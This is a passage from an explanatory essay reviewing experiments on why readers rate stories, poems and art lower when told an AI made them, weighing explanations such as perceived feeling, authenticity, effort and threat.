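Other data from Raj and colleagues give more support to the idea that beliefs about feeling matter. In their experiment on judging prose as art, readers who thought AI was the author rated the author's understanding of human feelings 1.07 points lower. Each additional point of understanding was associated with 0.47 more points of appeal. Statistically, the lower ratings of understanding could therefore account for a loss of 0.50 points (1.07 × 0.47), slightly more than the whole penalty of 0.45. The AI label also made the text seem eerier, but eeriness could account for only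 0.18 points.

This suggests that readers care more about whether an author understands feelings than about whether the text is unsettling. But they may not be thinking about feelings in particular. In the experiment that added only a name and gender, the AI label also lowered ratings of the author's ability to think, and those lower ratings could also account for more than the whole penalty. Ratings of thinking and feeling correlated at 0.86, so readers hardly distinguished between the two abilities.

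Experiments on visual art show that people can believe an artist feels very little and still like its work. Messingschlager and Appel showed 176 Germans, and then 381 Americans, one of four abstract pictures made by an AI, and told them it was by either an AI or "Mika J. Baker", an invented human. Participants rated the artist's capacities for feeling and thinking from 1 to 5, and their appreciation of the picture (how beautiful and moving they found it) from 1 to 7.

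| Rating | Germans: human / AI | Americans: human / AI |
|---|---|---|
| Artist's capacity to feel | 3.32 / 1.74 | 3.96 / 2.02 |
| Artist's capacity to think and plan | 3.22 / 2.74 | 3.85 / 2.54 |
| Appreciation of the picture | 2.54 / 2.53 | 2.60 / 2.48 |

Participants thought the AI felt far less than Baker did, but they appreciated its pictures about as much as Baker's. Across the two experiments, the pooled penalty was 0.06 standard deviations, and the 95% confidence interval excludes penalties larger than 0.23. Raj and colleagues found an average penalty of 0.24 for creative writing. So at least for abstract pictures, believing that the artist cannot feel is not enough to produce a penalty that large.

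Messingschlager and Appel nevertheless think the belief lowers appreciation. People who saw more feeling in the artist liked the picture more, and the researchers calculated that the AI's perceived lack of feeling lowered appreciation of its pictures by about 0.7 points. Something else about the AI must then have raised appreciation by almost as much. They suspected that people had low expectations of the AI's pictures, which the pictures then exceeded. But in the second experiment, the pictures exceeded expectations no more often when people thought an AI had made them.

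A simpler explanation is that people who like a picture credit its artist with more feeling. If so, there would be no hidden advantage to explain. The pictures were also unpopular with both groups, which may have left less room for a penalty, but Messingschlager and Appel saw no sign of this in the ratings.

ELIZA, a computer program Joseph Weizenbaum created in the 1960s, is an older example of a machine that people responded to without believing that it felt anything. It imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. Waytz and Norton report that users became deeply attached to it, even after learning that it was a program.

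### Why stories and stock forecasts gave different results

Reading about algorithms' humanlike abilities made people rely more on an algorithm's stock forecast, but reading about AI's emotional abilities did not make its stories more appealing. The article about emotional abilities changed people's beliefs only slightly, which is enough to explain the second result, but it is unclear why the article had so little effect.

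The answer may be that Raj and colleagues' participants already knew more about AI. Castelo and colleagues published their experiment in 2019, when many participants may not have known that algorithms could make music or recognise emotions. Raj and colleagues ran theirs in 2023 and 2024, after the launch of ChatGPT. By then, many participants would have had their own view of what AI could do, and a short article was less likely to change it. If people knew that AI could write a touching story and still marked it down, they must have had a reason other than doubting its ability.

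The reason could be that people value human origin for its own sake. A father who wants a drawing by his own daughter will not be satisfied with a better one by a neighbour's child, and a reader who wants a poem by a person may not be satisfied with one by a machine, even if the machine can feel. The experiments on pictures count against a general preference of this kind, because people liked the AI's pictures about as much as Baker's. But readers might still want a human author for a poem or story, where they are more likely to feel that somebody is speaking to them.

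None of these experiments can separate a preference for human origin from a belief that machines cannot feel, because none of them convinced readers that an AI had feelings. It may be easier to vary what readers believe about a human author's feelings. The researcher with the kitchen poem could tell some readers that the poet wrote it while grieving for her grandmother, others that she felt nothing and wrote it as an exercise, and the rest that an AI wrote it. If the exercise group rated the poem as low as the AI group did, a lack of feeling would be enough to explain the penalty. If they rated it as high as the grief group did, the penalty would have to come from some other difference between a person and a machine.

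## Or is it because the work seems less authentic, less effortful or a threat?

Readers could also rate a machine's poem lower for reasons that have nothing to do with feeling. They may think the poem isn't authentic, took no work, or threatens something special about being human. Or they may favour human writers without having anything against the machine. Any of these reasons could apply to a limerick as well as to an elegy, so none requires people to see writing poetry as emotional work.

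### What people mean by authentic

Researchers agree that authentic things are "real", "genuine" or "true", but *Authenticity* (Lehman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2019) found that they use the word in three senses. A sonnet, for example, might be authentic because it follows the rules for sonnets, which a machine can do as well as anyone. It might also be authentic because the poet named on the cover really wrote it, or because it says what the poet really thinks.

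In 2019, the psychologist Arthur Jago published experiments on whether algorithms can seem authentic. He distinguished type authenticity, which means fitting a category, from moral authenticity, which means being true to one's own values. According to Carroll and O'Connor's summary in *Comment on “Algorithms and Authenticity” by Arthur S. Jago* (2022), people saw algorithms as less authentic than humans, mostly because algorithms seemed to lack moral authenticity. People were fine with algorithms doing analytical work, but less happy when the work seemed to require the values and principles of a sentient being.

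Carroll and O'Connor think the results may reflect a general contrast between what is human and what isn't, more than anything specific to algorithms. They would like to see algorithms compared with one another, since people might find some hurricane-forecasting models, for example, more authentic than others if they knew how the models came about. They also note that Jago measured each kind of authenticity with only two questions. They doubt that type authenticity is enough to make a machine acceptable, since diners at a good Thai restaurant might object to robot cooks even if they followed every recipe. Readers might likewise object to a machine's sonnet even if it were faultless.

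Jago, Carroll and the poet Mariana Lin later tested whether knowing about an AI's human developer could make its work seem more authentic. In their five experiments, described by Beyer (2022), an AI called Cyrill designed graphics in one version and helped doctors interpret X-rays in another. In one experiment, some participants read that a famous computer scientist at Stanford had "put a great deal of thought and effort into Cyrill", and saw a photograph of the supposed developer. They rated the authenticity of Cyrill's work at 5.18 out of 7, higher than any other group. Making the AI more humanlike had a weaker effect, which fits Raj and colleagues' finding that giving an AI a name and a face did not reduce the penalty.

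In another of the five experiments, people saw a painting by an algorithm, and some also read a short description of the artist behind it. Those who read the description thought the painting was more authentic, said they would pay more for it and were more likely to recommend it for an award. They were no more likely to think a university should hang it in a museum.

These experiments changed how authentic a machine's work seemed, so they are more informative than a questionnaire. But participants who read the story about the Stanford scientist also learned that a famous person had worked hard, so they may have been responding to the effort or the prestige.

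### Originals and copies

Psychologists studied authenticity in art well before machines could write. In *Art and authenticity*, Newman and Bloom (2012) asked why people value an original artwork more than an identical duplicate. They proposed that people value the original more because it is a unique creative act and because the artist has touched it.

Jarrett (2012), in *The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork*, describes an experiment in which 180 people estimated the value of two paintings of the same covered bridge. Some read that two artists had painted the same scene by coincidence, and they valued the paintings about equally. The others read that one artist had copied the other, and they gave the copy an especially low value and the first painting an especially high one.

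In the other experiment, 256 people read about a sculptor making a bronze or a craftsman making furniture. They valued the sculpture much more if the sculptor had worked by hand rather than with machinery. This made far less difference for the furniture. Handwork takes effort in both cases, so effort alone can't explain the result, unless people reward effort only in art.

Physical contact with the poet is irrelevant to most poems, because the reader holds a printed copy that the poet never handled, but the creative act could still matter. A reader who thinks language models only recombine what people have written may see a machine's poem as a kind of copy, even if no original exists.

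*The Mind in the Object* offers a different explanation. Its experiments varied whether an object was symbolic, functional or merely aesthetic, whether it was made by hand or machine, and whether its symbolic content came from a person or software. The researchers concluded that people value symbolic objects as human expression, and that touch, uniqueness and creative performance could not explain this. They found no such effect for functional or aesthetic objects.

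That account fits poems because they consist entirely of symbols, but it fits a summary of share prices for the same reason. To explain why people would mind a machine's poem more, we would have to add that they read the poem as somebody's expression and the summary only as information.

### Work that took no effort

A program can write a poem in seconds, which could count against the poem if readers use effort as a clue to quality, as Kruger and colleagues (2004) proposed in *The effort heuristic*. In separate experiments, they asked people to judge a poem, paintings, and medieval arms and armour, and varied how much effort each seemed to have taken. People gave higher ratings to things they thought had taken more work.

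*"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited* (Ziano, Yeung and colleagues, 2023) repeated the first two experiments and replicated the result for paintings but not for the poem. A second, revised attempt at the poem experiment gave mixed results. The evidence is therefore weaker for creative writing than for painting.

People also don't always take effort as a good sign. In *Of great art and untalented artists*, Cho and Schwarz (2008) prompted some participants with the idea that good art takes effort and others with the idea that it takes talent. The idea participants were given affected what they inferred about an artwork from the effort behind it. Someone who thinks the best poems are written quickly won't mark a human poet down for speed, and may even take it as proof of talent. She might still mark down a machine, whose speed doesn't indicate talent, but her objection wouldn't be to its lack of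 effort.

### Defending what makes humans special

People may want to believe that creativity sets humans apart. A good machine-written poem challenges that belief, and readers can protect the belief by deciding that the poem isn't very good. If this explains the penalty, it should be larger among people who care more about human distinctiveness.

Abel and Johnson point to research on visual art which found that people with more "anthropocentric views of creativity", meaning those who reserve creativity for humans, were more biased against art by AI. However, a person who sincerely believes that machines can't be creative will rate a machine's picture as less creative just to be consistent, whether or not she feels threatened.

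Raj and colleagues measured threat more directly in two of their experiments, in which a total of 1,817 people read a story and then answered questions about whether they felt a threat to their identity. On average, readers who thought AI had written the story reported about 0.07 points less threat than those who didn't in one experiment, and about 0.04 points more in the other. Neither difference was statistically significant, and both experiments make an increase of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. People who felt more threatened also didn't like the stories any less, as the correlations between threat and appeal were only 0.01 and 0.04.

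This is fairly good evidence that feeling threatened is not why ordinary readers mark down a machine's story. It is weaker evidence against an unconscious defence, because people who protect themselves by marking the story down may feel no threat by the time they answer. Professional writers, who could lose work to machines, might also answer differently from a sample recruited online.

### Favouring humans without disliking machines

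Abel and Johnson compare the market for writing to the market for handmade goods, which sell for more than machine-made ones even when they work no better. Some people pay more for a handmade mug without disliking factory-made ones. If readers treat human writing this way, they give it extra credit because a person wrote it and don't mark machine writing down.

The reasons people gave Abel and Johnson partly support this. Of those who said they would pay more for human writing, 81% said it was more meaningful and 64% cared about the livelihoods of human writers, about twice the 33% who had ethical or environmental concerns about AI. But most people chose from a list the researchers had written, and their stated support for human writers didn't affect what they offered for the end of the story.

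Experiments in which some readers learned nothing about the author give mixed evidence on whether a human name raises ratings or an AI label lowers them. Todasco and Cesare's 200-word story scored lowest when it had no named author, which would fit a bonus for the human name, although none of the differences was significant. In Li and colleagues' experiment, disclosing that a person had worked alone did not noticeably raise ratings, which fits a penalty for AI. Raj and colleagues always named either a human or an AI, so their sixteen experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations.

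Readers penalised a person who had used AI about as much as an AI working alone. Loyalty to humans can't easily explain this unless it extends only to people who write without AI, because a story by a person using AI still has a human author whom readers could favour.

### Calculating what each rating accounts for

Raj and colleagues think authenticity explains the penalty best. They argue that people see the creative work of machines as "relatively inauthentic and therefore less worthy of their appreciation", as Michigan Ross reports. They measured perceived authenticity in eight of the sixteen experiments, and each time it could statistically account for all or most of the penalty.

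In their experiment with first-person and third-person stories, the AI label lowered enjoyment of the third-person stories by 0.237 points and ratings of their authenticity by 0.440 points. Among readers who saw the same label and the same version, each extra point of authenticity went with 0.549 more points of enjoyment. Multiplying 0.440 by 0.549 gives 0.242 points, enough to account for the whole drop in enjoyment.

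The same readers also rated their emotional response to the story and how much effort seemed to have gone into it. The label lowered emotional response by 0.389 points, and each extra point of emotional response went with 0.549 more points of enjoyment. Multiplying the two gives 0.214 points, or 90% of the penalty. The label lowered perceived effort by 1.229 points, and each extra point of effort went with 0.439 more points of enjoyment, which gives 0.540 points, more than twice the penalty.

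Raj and colleagues collected the same ratings in their two experiments with human and non-human characters. The table gives the results for the third-person stories and for the stories about humans, in points of enjoyment:

| | Third-person stories | Stories about humans, first experiment | Stories about humans, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty to explain | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Authenticity accounts for | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
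| Emotional response accounts for | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Effort accounts for | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Authenticity and emotional response were about equally good explanations, though emotional response did slightly better in one of the three experiments. Authenticity has more evidence mainly because Raj and colleagues kept measuring it in later experiments, where they did not ask about the reader's emotional response or the author's effort.

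Authenticity also doesn't explain the whole penalty. For the first-person stories, it accounted for 0.29 of the 0.43 points of lost enjoyment, and the remaining 0.14 is probably too large to be due to chance. In the first experiment with non-human characters, the label still lowered creativity ratings of the stories about humans by a significant 0.14 points after adjustment for authenticity.

### Why the calculation can't pick a winner

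Readers of the third-person stories gave eight ratings that might explain the penalty, including how profound, meaningful and human the story seemed. If we do the same calculation for each rating, the results add up to 1.83 points, but the whole penalty is only 0.24 points, so the eight can't all be separate causes.

The ratings overlap because people who liked a story tended to rate it highly on everything. Authenticity ratings correlated at 0.63 with emotional response, 0.57 with effort and 0.66 with meaningfulness. A reader may form one general impression of a story and answer every question from it. If the AI label lowers that impression, it will lower all her ratings, and each of them will seem to explain why she enjoyed the story less.

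The order of events is a problem too, as in any mediation analysis. Readers already knew whether they liked the story when they rated its authenticity and effort, so some may have decided it seemed fake only after getting bored.

The result for effort shows why this kind of calculation needs caution. Among readers who gave the same rating for effort, those who thought AI was the author enjoyed the third-person stories 0.30 points more. Taken literally, this means people would prefer the machine's story if they thought the machine had worked as hard as a person. More likely, the calculation mixes two things. Readers assume that a story they enjoyed took work, so their ratings of effort and enjoyment rise together. They also know that a program writes quickly, so the AI label lowers their ratings of effort whether or not they care about effort.

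A general impression can't fully explain these results, though. Across the first-person and third-person stories, the label lowered ratings of effort by roughly 0.86 standard deviations, authenticity by 0.33, and both enjoyment and emotional response by 0.24. If the label affected only the general impression, it shouldn't have lowered effort and authenticity more than enjoyment. Readers seem to conclude from the label that the work took less effort and is less authentic, but the calculation doesn't show whether they like the work less for those reasons.

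### Evidence from changing the author

Comparing different labels avoids part of this problem, because the researchers assign the labels at random. In the last two of Raj and colleagues' experiments on people who write with AI, readers also rated the story's authenticity and the author's emotional abilities. The table shows how much each label lowered the ratings compared with a story by a person alone:

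| Rating | ChatGPT's stories: AI / person using AI | Prize-winning stories: AI / person using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal | 0.33 / 0.44 | 0.39 / 0.39 |
| Authenticity | 0.53 / 0.55 | 0.47 / 0.56 |
| Author's emotional abilities | 1.01 / 0.58 | 1.04 / 0.73 |

Readers thought a person using AI had much more emotional ability than an AI alone, yet a story labelled as the person's lost at least as much appeal as one labelled as the AI's. If beliefs about emotional ability caused the loss, the person's story should have lost less. Perceived authenticity fits the results better, since both labels lowered it by similar amounts.

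It would be a mistake to treat this as settled.

Raj and colleagues did not ask about effort in these two experiments. Readers may have thought the person who used AI was lazy or was taking credit for a machine's work, and either suspicion could make the writing seem less authentic and less appealing.

A more direct test would keep the AI label and change how authentic or effortful a text seems. Jago, Carroll and Lin came closest with a painting that everyone knew an algorithm had made, because only some people read about the artist behind it. Kruger and colleagues varied effort directly, but for human work. A researcher could combine the two approaches by telling some readers that a programmer spent three years building a model to write about her grandmother's kitchen, and others that she typed a single request into a chatbot.

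### When authentic means sincerely felt

Authenticity and emotion may sometimes be the same explanation. Jago, Carroll and Lin did not tell participants what "authentic" meant. "If they say it's authentic, I'm going to interpret it as authentic," Carroll told Beyer. A reader who calls the kitchen poem inauthentic because nobody missed the grandmother is objecting to a lack of feeling, much as Tolstoy would have. Her answer would count as evidence for the authenticity explanation, but it would support Köbis and Mossink's suggestion equally well.

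The explanations separate when a human author lacks one of the qualities that a machine seems to lack. The table shows how three imaginary authors of the same poem would compare with an AI:

| Stated author | Felt the emotion? | Worked hard? | Expressed their own view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A widower who wrote it in ten minutes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A poet who spent weeks on the metre and felt nothing | No | Yes | No |
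| A philosopher who calmly wrote down a belief about death | No | No | Yes |
| An AI | No | No | No |

If readers penalised the unfeeling poet as much as the AI, effort alone would not make a poem acceptable. If they accepted the calm philosopher, authenticity would matter even without emotion. If they accepted only the widower, sincere feeling would be the better explanation.

No experiment has made this comparison, but two results suggest that authenticity can matter without much emotion. Haverals and Martin's readers preferred passages labelled as human, though the passages were mostly jokes about style. Abel and Johnson compared people who said they would pay more for human writing with people who said the author made no difference. The AI label's effect differed most between the two groups on ratings of authenticity and predictability, while the differences on emotional engagement were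 small and not significant. Those who valued human writing more seem to have found the machine's story less authentic but not much less engaging, although a story can engage readers who think nobody meant what it says.
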